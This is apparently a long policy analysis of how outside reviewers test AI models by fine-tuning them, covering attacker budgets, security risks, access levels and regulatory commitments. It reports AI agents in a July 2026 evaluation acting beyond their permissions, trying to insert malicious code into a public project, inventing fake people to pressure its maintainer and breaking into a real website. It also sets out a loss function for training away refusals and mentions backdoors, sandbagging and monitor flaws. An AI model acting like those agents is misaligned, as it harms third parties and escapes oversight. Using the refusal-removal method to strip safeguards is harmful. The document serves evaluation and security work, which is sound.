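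| The developer fine-tunes and the reviewer checks | Whether the developer's methods and evidence support its conclusion | Whether an approach that the developer did not try would work |
| The reviewer tests a helpful-only model | What the model can do when it does not refuse | What further training would add |
| The reviewer fine-tunes an open-weight substitute | Whether a method works, and what attackers can already obtain | Whether the model under review would respond in the same way |

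OpenAI's argument about infrastructure is strongest for negative results, because a wealthy attacker might succeed where a small organisation failed to make a model dangerous. But a positive result would be convincing however small the organisation, and more worrying because the attack was cheap. An independent run on a modest budget can therefore be worthwhile, especially if the reviewer has specialist data that the developer lacks.

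Testing a helpful-only model takes much less computing. OpenAI gave such models to subject-matter experts when it assessed ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The experts worked through their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice. The gpt-oss results suggest this kind of test can capture a large share of the risk, because most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool. The test would miss an ability that the model conceals for some reason other than refusal training, as Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models did.

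A substitute model is most useful for working out a method before applying it to the real target. OpenAI did something similar with o4-mini, although that model is closed. When the reviewer has no access to the target, the conclusion depends on how similar the two models are, which perhaps only the developer knows.

OpenAI's arrangement seems a reasonable minimum for an open-weight release. The developer does the expensive training, and outsiders check the method and test the result. A small independent training run would cover some of what this arrangement misses. For a closed model that customers can't fine-tune, a helpful-only version is usually the better starting point.

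### Was the imitated attacker strong enough?

A worst-case test can fail if the tester spends too little. The budget OpenAI assumed was fairly generous for this model. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 graphics processors, or $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, so even $1 million would buy about a quarter of that computing time. The same sum would cover a much smaller share of the computation used to train a larger model, so developers can't simply reuse the figure.

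Data and tools were probably tighter limits than computing power. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small, lacked examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that their agent software was basic. They also did not add back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They tried several other ways to raise the cyber scores, but none added more than four percentage points. This suggests that more effort of the same kind would have gained little, but it doesn't rule out gains from better data.

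Training length matters more when a developer relies on a tamper-resistant defence. As its full title indicates, *A Few Steps Further* argues that continued training erodes defences against malicious fine-tuning, and the attacker chooses how long to train.

The test could also overestimate the danger from ordinary attackers, since OpenAI used its best internal training methods and assembled some data that a novice could not. A single result is therefore hard to interpret unless the report specifies the attacker. Two developers could both report that a model passed a worst-case test after imitating very different attackers. Hossain and colleagues note that researchers have no standard way to evaluate tamper resistance, and differences in data, measures and attack settings make results hard to compare.

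### How the baseline drifts upward

Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense because if attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another prevents little harm and loses the benefits of openness. However, every release raises the baseline against which the next is compared.

Suppose developers release any model that exceeds the best existing open-weight model by at most $\varepsilon$ points. If the baseline starts at $b_0$, then after $n$ releases it can be as high as

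$$b_n = b_0 + n\varepsilon$$

With $b_0 = 40$ and $\varepsilon = 3$, the seventh release could score 61 and exceed a danger threshold of 60, even though no developer had added more than 3 points.

The baseline for judging gpt-oss changed while OpenAI was still testing the model. OpenAI initially compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with its fine-tuned model. The case for release became stronger because competitors had published better models, even though gpt-oss's own capabilities had not changed.

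Wallace and colleagues warn of this drift and recommend considering absolute risk as well. An absolute threshold prevents the drift only if the developer keeps it fixed, and outsiders can't verify that when the threshold is secret. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review the cumulative effect of releases and set a lower threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones.

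### How long a result stays valid

Published weights remain available while attack methods improve. Better agent software could make an old model more effective, and newer models could write better training examples for it. If such progress raised a model's score by 5 points a year, a 12-point margin would last less than two and a half years.

Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change the training data, methods, tools or form of release. This helps with the next model, but if a new test shows that an already published model is dangerous, the developer can only warn others and support defences. It therefore makes sense for the test before release to allow for several years of progress, and for the developer to state its date, budget and methods so that others can judge when it is outdated.

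### Which open-weight releases reported a test in 2026?

Tse and colleagues call worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight release. There is little public evidence that three prominent releases from 2026 were evaluated this way.

| Release | Safety evidence described | Adversarial fine-tuning test |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Vetted security partners tested it before Z.ai published the weights | Not mentioned in Tse and colleagues' account |
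| Muse Glimmer (Meta, August) | Benchmarks, comparison with other models and inferred risk levels | None described in the model card |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta, October) | Extra safety training and internal release criteria | Not mentioned in Mint's report |

Z.ai, a co-author of the framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages because of concern about dual-use risks, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Those evaluations may have included adversarial fine-tuning, but this is unclear from the framework's description.

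Meta relied partly on inference to assess the risks of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, rates cyber and loss-of-control risks as moderate or lower because the model is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same ratings. This inference is reasonable for the unmodified model but less secure for modified versions, since fine-tuning could improve a weaker model in one narrow domain.

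Meta did run six biology and chemistry benchmarks on Muse Glimmer. The copy of the model card on Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* page shows that the model scored roughly in line with others of its size, and below the larger open-weight model Kimi K3 on all six. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to materially enable new threats. That conclusion relies on a baseline set by earlier open releases, so it is subject to the same drift.

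Muse Spark Open is much larger, with 816 billion parameters. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training because users can modify its weights, and says it passed the company's release criteria. The extra training makes the released version safer, but the experiments on fine-tuning give little reason to expect the added safety to withstand fine-tuning by a determined attacker. Meta keeps its newer Muse Wonder model closed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, the company says it generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons.

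A full adversarial test for every open-weight model would be wasteful. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that even among the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face, some are about 400 times larger than others. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for releases that exceed the closed frontier, use standard evaluations for those that match it, and apply lighter checks to models well below it. Under this approach, Muse Glimmer might need only a modest test. Published results would be much more useful for Muse Spark Open, which Meta describes as the most powerful open-weight model any US company has released.

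## Security risks of letting reviewers fine-tune

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, not just reviewers. With a closed model, the developer has to let an outsider alter weights it otherwise keeps private. The reviewer may also need to make the model more dangerous in order to test it properly, and that version could cause harm if it leaked.

### What fine-tuning leaves behind

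Fine-tuning produces a second model that keeps its new behaviour until someone deletes it, whereas querying leaves the original model unchanged. If a reviewer has trained away the second model's refusals, anyone who gains access to it can use it for harm without a jailbreak.

A reviewer's fine-tuning also creates sensitive material: the training set, the tuned weights and any saved checkpoints, transcripts of the model's answers, and the credentials that let the reviewer start training jobs.

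A stolen training set could be more useful to a thief than the tuned weights, which may be only a small LoRA adapter that does nothing without the base model. The training set works on any model the thief can fine-tune, including open-weight models that are free to download. Since such data can cost far more than the computing power, a leaked set of truly dangerous examples could give an attacker the most expensive part of the work, even if the developer's weights stayed safe.

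The reviewer also has test questions to protect. If the developer's staff can read these questions, they could train the next model on them, and the test would no longer measure much.

### The RUSI taskforce's ratings

In May 2026, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published a paper that maps these risks, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). It covers only closed models, and only reviewers who are companies or independent researchers, not government bodies. It draws on three online workshops between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individual experts. The 39 people involved included evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI companies. Google supported the project, but the paper includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's.

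The paper sorts the dangers into seven risk categories and adds an eighth, weaponisation, for the harm that can result from them. It rates each type of access against each category. A rating is high if the access is a main route to the harm, so that the attack would be much harder without it, medium if the access helps meaningfully, and low if its contribution is indirect or limited. The table gives the ratings for write access to the model's internals, which includes fine-tuning.

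| Risk | Rating | Why write access matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | A thief could take a copy that no longer refuses, but would still need a way to get the weights out |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model) | Not applicable | Changing weights does not in itself reveal how the developer produced them |
| Model manipulation | High | An attacker could poison the model, remove its safety controls or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour |
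| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Fine-tuning can remove refusals directly, so the attacker needs no clever prompt |
| Weaponisation | High | An attacker could use a planted backdoor to set off harmful behaviour |
| Accidental exposure | Medium | An experiment could give the model dangerous behaviour that nobody intended |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | An intruder with the reviewer's login could gain further privileges |
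| Access that outlasts the project | High | Someone could go on altering the model after the review has ended |

Write access has four high ratings, and no other type of access has more than two. Hurel and colleagues conclude that it carries the highest risk, because an attacker can use it to tamper with the model's behaviour directly. Read access to the weights has high ratings only for theft and accidental exposure, and ordinary querying only for jailbreaks.

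These ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and open to reclassification. They also warn that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. Their main example of manipulation is WormGPT, a criminal chatbot whose creator claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model, on data about malware. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can produce a harmful tool, but it is very little help in estimating how often a reviewer with supervised access to a closed model would produce one.

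The matrix also gives the same ratings to a reviewer who trains an adapter through a programming interface and a reviewer who can overwrite any weight, because both have write access. Hurel and colleagues describe manipulation as a lasting change that affects all later users, whereas a jailbreak ends with the session. But manipulation affects other users only if they share the altered copy, so its rating should probably be lower if the developer gives the reviewer a separate copy.

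### Malice, stolen credentials, accidents and trade secrets

A security team has to plan for different failures in different ways, even when the same file leaks in each of them.

A malicious reviewer might sell the training data, try to steal the weights or sabotage the model. Even if the reviewer sabotages only a separate copy that the developer will delete, the developer might later use that copy's transcripts as training data. Subliminal learning could then pass a planted trait to the developer's next model, especially if that model and the reviewer's copy share a starting point. It would be sensible for developers to exclude the outputs of reviewers' models from their own training data.

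None of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues describe involved a reviewer who deliberately stole or sabotaged a model, with the possible exception of the LLaMA leak. Companies also face a risk of theft by insiders even if they give reviewers no access. Hurel and colleagues cite the case of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres.

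An honest reviewer can still let an attacker in by losing control of a login. Hurel and colleagues give an example from business software. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used the tokens to copy large amounts of data. The companies trusted Drift, so the attackers did not have to break into Salesforce itself. A small evaluation group with access to several developers' models would be a similarly attractive target.

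In April 2026, a small group in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. They reportedly used the credentials of a forum member who worked for one of Anthropic's outside evaluation contractors. Fortune (2026) describes the member's job as only part of how the group got in. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment. Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity.

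The case doesn't fit neatly into either category because the login apparently belonged to someone in the group. The group used the model, but there is no suggestion that they fine-tuned it. If the login had also allowed training, they could have tried to remove the model's refusals, which is a good reason to keep permission to train separate from permission to query.

Information about fine-tuning can leak by accident, even without an attacker. An Anthropic contractor publicly exposed a folder of guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning the company's models. Business Insider found no evidence that anyone had misused it.

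Developers also fear that reviewers will use legitimate access to work out trade secrets. Hurel and colleagues cite research by Nicholas Carlini and others that extracted part of a commercial language model. Fine-tuning may offer extra clues, because a training job's running time and how fast its loss falls both depend on the model's size and earlier training. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that AI companies were worried about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. That report concerned staff working inside the companies' offices, who would see much more than training times and loss curves.

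### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers LLaMA, a language model it was developing. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protections, and classify it as accidental exposure.

The leak was accidental on Meta's part, but somebody who had the files must have shared them, deliberately or through carelessness. Meta approved who received a copy but had no technical means of controlling what they did with it.

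The more researchers receive a copy of the model, the more likely a leak becomes, even if the developer trusts each of them. If each recipient independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the files (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is about 0.5% with five recipients and 63% with a thousand.

The leak is strong evidence against sending weights to reviewers, but weaker evidence against letting them fine-tune, because a reviewer can start a training job on the developer's servers and use the resulting model without receiving the weights.

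### Securing the test environment

The environment where a reviewer runs the fine-tuned model can also be a security risk. Two incidents in July 2026 revealed weaknesses in the environments that experienced evaluators were using. Neither incident arose from fine-tuning access; in both, the evaluators were testing how well existing models could attack computer systems.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the UK government, gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It deliberately allowed them to use the internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project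 and invented fake people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The unsanctioned actions began on July 25, and AISI noticed them on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic to the anonymity network Tor. AISI then contained the incident within about an hour. The evaluation had no dedicated live monitoring. AISI now plans to add it, require a justification each time it grants internet access, and design tests assuming that a capable model may go beyond its instructions.

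OpenAI (2026) described both incidents in a notice on August 4. In the second, the evaluation company Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The target's invented name happened to match a real domain, so a model broke into the website there, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. It also found and used credentials for the site.

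OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while at AISI, reused a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public view. Separate test runs can therefore affect one another if they share a network, even when each runs on its own machine.

OpenAI said it would review how it identifies high-risk evaluations, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions. A fine-tuning project needs the same rules, and arguably stricter ones, because training a model to comply with harmful requests removes one possible restraint on its behavior.

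### How the controls work

The most important control is to keep the weights on the developer's servers. The reviewer uploads examples, chooses settings, starts the job and queries the fine-tuned model, while the server blocks downloads of the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) places the broadest version of this arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, just below full access.

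The developer can also limit how much data leaves the server. With a limit of 100 megabytes a day, an intruder who hid weights in the outgoing traffic would need more than nine years to extract a model the size of GPT-3, at 350 gigabytes, but about eight hours to extract a 35-megabyte adapter for it. A traffic limit therefore protects a large model well but gives almost no protection to an adapter, a training set or a transcript.

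Fine-tuning an isolated copy of the model protects the developer's other users. With LoRA this is fairly simple, because the server can apply the adapter only to requests from the reviewer's account. Hurel and colleagues rate manipulation as a high risk of write access, but their table of controls has no entry for it. The closest item, sandboxed fine-tuning, is listed under jailbreaks. As an easy additional check, the developer could compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the production weights before and after the project, since changing even one weight would change the fingerprint.

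Secure enclaves can, in principle, let the reviewer and the developer keep their secrets from each other during testing. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the server's administrators can't easily read it. It can also send a signed statement of which program it is running. The reviewer can check that statement before sending the test questions, and the developer can be confident that the program will release only scores and approved answers. But if the program is allowed to release a dangerous answer, the enclave won't stop it, and the enclave may have flaws of its own.

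Other controls deal mostly with people. Hurel and colleagues recommend security screening, hardware keys for logging in, credentials that expire automatically, and logs that someone reviews. Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen login. A three-week credential could be used for at most three weeks, about a seventeenth of the maximum for a one-year credential.

Contracts can require reviewers to delete data, report breaches, disclose dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours, and not collect answers to train a rival model. They can also protect researchers who act in good faith. Reuters reports that companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch reviewers work and barring reviewers from working at two companies at once. Contracts help mainly by making people careful beforehand, since they cannot bring back leaked weights.

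Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation preferable to remote access but unfeasible in 2025. By the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, had each sent one researcher to work on site at OpenAI in a pilot review of its system for monitoring AI agents. According to the Straits Times article *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers and gave them devices that never left the building. Under this strict supervision, the pair still found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. The review did not involve fine-tuning, and such an arrangement would be hard to extend to dozens of reviewers.

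Confidentiality rules meant to stop leaks could also stop a reviewer from explaining why a model is dangerous. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk, and that this can lead to disputes and redactions.

### One engagement, asset by asset

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an unreleased closed model has a dormant ability to find security flaws in software. It gives three named reviewers three weeks. They may train adapters on a helpful-only copy of the model, using up to 500 examples they choose, and test the results on a simulated network.

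| Asset | Main danger | Controls | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Theft | No downloads; a limit on outgoing data | An attacker breaks through the developer's own security |
| Production model | Sabotage | A separate copy for the reviewers; fingerprints before and after | Staff reuse the reviewers' transcripts as training data |
| Adapters and checkpoints | Someone else uses a model that never refuses | Only the reviewers' accounts can load them; deletion at the end | A backup survives |
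| Training examples | An attacker uses them on another model | Encrypted storage; few people can read them | A reviewer keeps a private copy |
| Transcripts | Dangerous answers or trade secrets leak | Only scores and checked excerpts leave the server | The developer withholds an embarrassing result |
| Credentials | An intruder poses as a reviewer | Hardware keys; separate rights to train and query; expiry after 21 days | The intruder acts within the three weeks |
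| Test network | The model attacks real systems | No internet by default; live monitoring; agreed stop conditions | A configuration error opens a connection |

Before training anything, the team could run a weak, harmless model in the test network and have it try to connect to systems outside. That would catch an open connection like the one at Irregular while it could do little harm. The reviewers should also check that the task can be solved within the rules. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to conclude that it couldn't, which may have encouraged them to look elsewhere.

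During the three weeks, someone at the developer has to read the logs and have the authority to stop a run. The logs should record which dataset produced which adapter and who queried it. But if they also recorded every test question in readable form, the developer would learn what is on the test. Encrypting the stored questions with a key that the reviewers hold would avoid this but make live monitoring harder.

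Deleting the files at the end of a review conflicts with the need to keep evidence. If the reviewers report that eight examples unlocked a dangerous ability and the developer disputes it, nobody can repeat the test once the adapter and the examples are gone. One compromise is to delete the adapters, which anyone can rebuild from the data and settings, and keep a single encrypted copy of the examples that needs both parties' keys to open. The developer should then check its backups for remaining copies, because many systems copy files automatically.

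The training examples are the hardest asset to protect, because the reviewers wrote them and will still know how to write more after their accounts expire. Choosing reviewers carefully therefore matters more here than any technical control. The developer can also ask them to use as few examples as the test allows. The experiments on hidden capabilities suggest that a handful is often enough, and a small set would be less useful to a thief than a large one.

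### When is access worth the risk?

A developer could avoid all these risks by refusing to let reviewers fine-tune its model, but it might then release a model whose dangers nobody had found. The first recommendation on the summary page for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. This recommendation leaves open how much risk is acceptable for a given review.

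Let $q$ be the probability that fine-tuning reveals a serious hazard that other tests would have missed and that the developer then fixes, and let $H$ be the harm this avoids. For each asset $i$, let $\ell_i$ be the extra probability that it leaks because of the fine-tuning access, and $L_i$ the harm if it does. Access is worthwhile, leaving aside its ordinary costs, if

$$q\,H > \sum_i \ell_i L_i$$

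The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose $H$ is 1,000 units and $q$ is 1%, so the expected benefit is 10 units. A leak of the weights would cause 5,000 units of harm, a leak of the training set 200 and a leak of the transcripts 50. The training set has a 1% chance of leaking and the transcripts have a 2% chance, which together add 3 units of expected harm. The weights have a 1% chance of leaking if the reviewers download them and a 0.01% chance if they stay on the developer's servers.

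| Arrangement | Expected benefit | Expected harm from leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers download the weights | 10 | 50 + 3 = 53 |
| Reviewers train on the developer's servers with their own data | 10 | 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 |
| Reviewers train on the developer's servers with the developer's data | 3 | 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 |

Keeping the weights on the servers makes the project worthwhile, which it wasn't before. In the last row, the developer also chooses the training data. This lowers $q$ to 0.3%, because the reviewers can no longer try anything the developer hadn't thought of, and the project is no longer worthwhile. A restriction that costs nothing to apply can therefore still do harm if it reduces what the reviewers can find by more than it reduces leaks.

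Nobody knows the real values. The probability of a leak is hard to estimate because companies disclose few incidents, and $q$ is at least as uncertain because there is little evidence on what outside reviewers add. The inequality is more useful for comparing two arrangements for the same model, where $H$ and $L_i$ stay the same and only the probabilities change.

A developer might refuse access that would benefit the public because a leak hurts its business directly, while much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on other people. If the developer bore a tenth of the harm avoided and half of the harm from leaks, the second arrangement would spare it 1 unit of harm and expose it to 1.75, compared with 10 and 3.5 for society as a whole. It could then honestly conclude that access wasn't worth the risk. Regulators would then have a reason to require access, or to make the developer bear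 more of the cost of hazards it fails to find.

### Where others can already fine-tune

The $\ell_i$ in the inequality include only the risk that the reviewer adds, which depends on who else can change the model. Once an open-weight model is public, the reviewer adds almost nothing to the risk of theft or manipulation, but the risk from the training examples and transcripts remains. Before release, the weights need protection because the developer may decide not to publish them, perhaps in response to what the reviewer finds.

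The risk from a fine-tuning service for paying customers, such as Google's, falls in between. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service has 1,000 customers and each has a 0.1% chance per year of training a seriously harmful model. The developer should then expect one such model a year on average. Adding a reviewer with the same access and the same chance would raise that figure to 1.001. If switching off data screening for the reviewer made that chance ten times as high, the figure would be 1.01. A company that accepts the risk from its customers would find it hard to justify refusing a vetted reviewer on security grounds alone.

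Comparing a reviewer's access with a customer's only works if both get the same model. Reviewers often ask for a model that the company has not released, or for a version without refusals or filters. The comparison also changes when a company closes its fine-tuning service, as OpenAI is doing. Once customers can no longer start training jobs, a reviewer who fine-tunes an OpenAI model will be one of very few outsiders able to do so.

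For a closed model that no customer can fine-tune, nearly all of the risk from outside write access comes from the reviewer, so the strict version of the engagement above seems justified. But the developer's own employees can already alter the model. The developer could start by identifying the internal controls that would stop an employee from taking an adapter or a training set, and apply at least those to the reviewer. If it has none, refusing the reviewer would leave most of the problem in place.

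## What access reviewers get and what the rules require

Few public documents show a developer giving an outside reviewer the right to fine-tune a closed model. In 2023 and 2024, reviewers mostly had query access, and Google DeepMind did not let outside testers fine-tune Gemini. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, but through OpenAI's paid service, as any customer could.

Since then, reviewers have mainly gained better versions of a model to query. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as launch candidates. METR (2026) reports that for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without safeguards) and the model's raw reasoning, all through a programming interface. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for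 its coding software and answered a questionnaire about risk. METR does not list fine-tuning, which it probably would have mentioned if OpenAI had allowed it.

Government institutes have sometimes received more access. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details of known weaknesses. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

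### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels (AL1 to AL3) so that companies, reviewers and regulators could describe reviewer access in the same terms. Each level sets what a reviewer can do with the model, what the company discloses about it, and how long the reviewer has. Each higher level includes everything in the levels below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
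|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries to the model, its checkpoints and a helpful-only version; raw reasoning; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the reviewer's own data; control over sampling; token probabilities; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; full access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt; sensitive topics in the training data; the safeguards and how well they perform | Settings for tools and sampling; how the company ran its own tests | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports |
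| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

AL2 is the first level that includes fine-tuning. The reviewer chooses the training examples, and the company does not filter them. This is more access than a typical paid service gives, since such a service would screen out many of the examples a reviewer needs.

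At AL3, the reviewer can also decide what the training rewards and penalises. For example, a reviewer who wants the model to stop refusing could lower

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} - \lambda\, L_{\text{refusals}}$$

where $L_{\text{answers}}$ is the usual loss on good answers to dangerous questions, $L_{\text{refusals}}$ is the loss on refusals of the same questions, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. The first term makes the answers more likely and the second directly makes the refusals less likely. A reviewer with AL2 access could supply the answers but would have no way to add the second term. A custom loss can also include the model's activations, which a reviewer may want to target when looking for a concealed ability.

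Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly feasible for frontier companies, because programming interfaces, secure enclaves and non-disclosure agreements can probably contain the remaining security risks. Companies may be less confident, since the RUSI taskforce rated write access as the riskiest.

The paper also describes AL2 as the current state of the art. Its evidence on fine-tuning is thin, because Charnock and colleagues cite one OpenAI document from 2023, which seems to concern the company's service for customers rather than an arrangement with reviewers. They acknowledge that they relied on public information and that companies may give reviewers different access.

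### Grey-box or white-box?

Casper and colleagues count all fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues reserve that label for fine-tuning with a custom loss function.

The difference could matter in a contract that promises a reviewer "grey-box access". The reviewer could expect to train the model, as the newer scheme allows, while the developer could provide token probabilities and a few activations and say it had kept its promise under the older one. A contract that lists the permitted actions, such as training adapters on up to 500 unscreened examples, would be safer.

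The label could also affect what European rules appear to require of a company, because Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to terms in the EU's code of practice. They treat grey-box access as "the state of the art" and white-box access as "more innovative". If all fine-tuning counted as white-box, a company could refuse to let reviewers fine-tune its model and still claim to meet the state of the art.

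### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but it does not specify which kinds of model access are appropriate. A company may follow "best practice", the state of the art or something more innovative, but following best practice does not guarantee that the company complies.

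For monitoring after release, signatories must provide the versions of the model with the fewest safety measures, and the model's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that reviewers should get similar versions before release, since the security risks are much the same. That would entitle reviewers to use something close to a helpful-only model, but not to train it.

The Code's best support for letting reviewers fine-tune a model is its appendix on safeguards, which requires evaluators to check how well safeguards work, including under adversarial pressure. Charnock and colleagues read this as suggesting that evaluators may need to fine-tune the model. A company could reply that jailbreak prompts already apply such pressure, which would be a weak reply for a model that users can fine-tune but a more reasonable one for a model that they can't. A reviewer can therefore use the Code to argue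 for fine-tuning access, but the Code does not clearly give them a right to it.

According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is more direct and recommends giving reviewers fine-tuning access when users can fine-tune the model. This is a sensible minimum, but it will soon do much less to secure access to OpenAI's closed models. The company will finish closing its self-serve platform to new training jobs in January 2027, and could then argue that the condition no longer applies.

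The Code is clearer about time, stating that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had about a week.

Short schedules are a particular problem for fine-tuning because reviewers have to prepare data, train the model, test it and often try again. Suppose each attempt takes two business days and has a 20% chance of bringing out a hidden ability. Two attempts in one week would have a 36% chance of success, and ten attempts in 20 business days would have an 89% chance. The real gain would be smaller, since later attempts often fail for the same reasons as earlier ones, but a reviewer with only a week has little time to correct even a simple mistake.

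A drawback of more time is that the company may keep changing the model during those 20 days and release a different version from the one the reviewer received. An adapter trained on the earlier checkpoint might behave differently on the final model, so the reviewer would need time to repeat at least the most important run.

### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent reviewers work inside the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by promising the same, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in his newsletter thezvi. The promises came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an incident that had raised public concern about how well companies control their models.

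Neither pledge, as reported, mentions fine-tuning. But an employee who studies a model's safety would normally be able to train copies of it, so employee-level access should include fine-tuning for a reviewer doing the same work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR, in an October proposal on evaluating unreleased models, wanted reviewers to have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

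OpenAI made a weaker commitment in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that it and other AI companies signed later in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. A company could meet that description without giving anyone write access.

### OpenAI's agreements with four reviewers

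On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table summarises the published terms and news accounts of them.

| Reviewer | Task | Access described | Right to train a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models secretly work against their developers | Code, datasets, training records, queries to checkpoints | Not mentioned |
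| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records | Not mentioned, though "elicitation experiments" could include it |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests and transcripts | Not mentioned, though Transluce can request more access |
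| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software | Unclear |

None of these descriptions clearly includes a right to fine-tune, though they don't rule it out. In passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI promises Apollo and Transluce the tools and computing power they need for independent testing, which might cover a training job.

Apollo Research has the largest team, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their own or their successors' controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can see the rewards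 and available reasoning from reinforcement learning runs and query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

Training records can show that subversive behaviour became more common during training, but establishing why from records alone is harder. If Apollo suspected that a grader was rewarding models for hiding mistakes, the most direct test would be to train two copies from the same checkpoint, one with the original grader and one with a corrected version. If only the first copy learned to hide mistakes, the grader would be the likely cause. Apollo would need write access to do this, or OpenAI would have to run the experiment to Apollo's design.

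METR has a narrower assignment, limited to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, though it can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this covers less than METR proposed in October. The two are still negotiating a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

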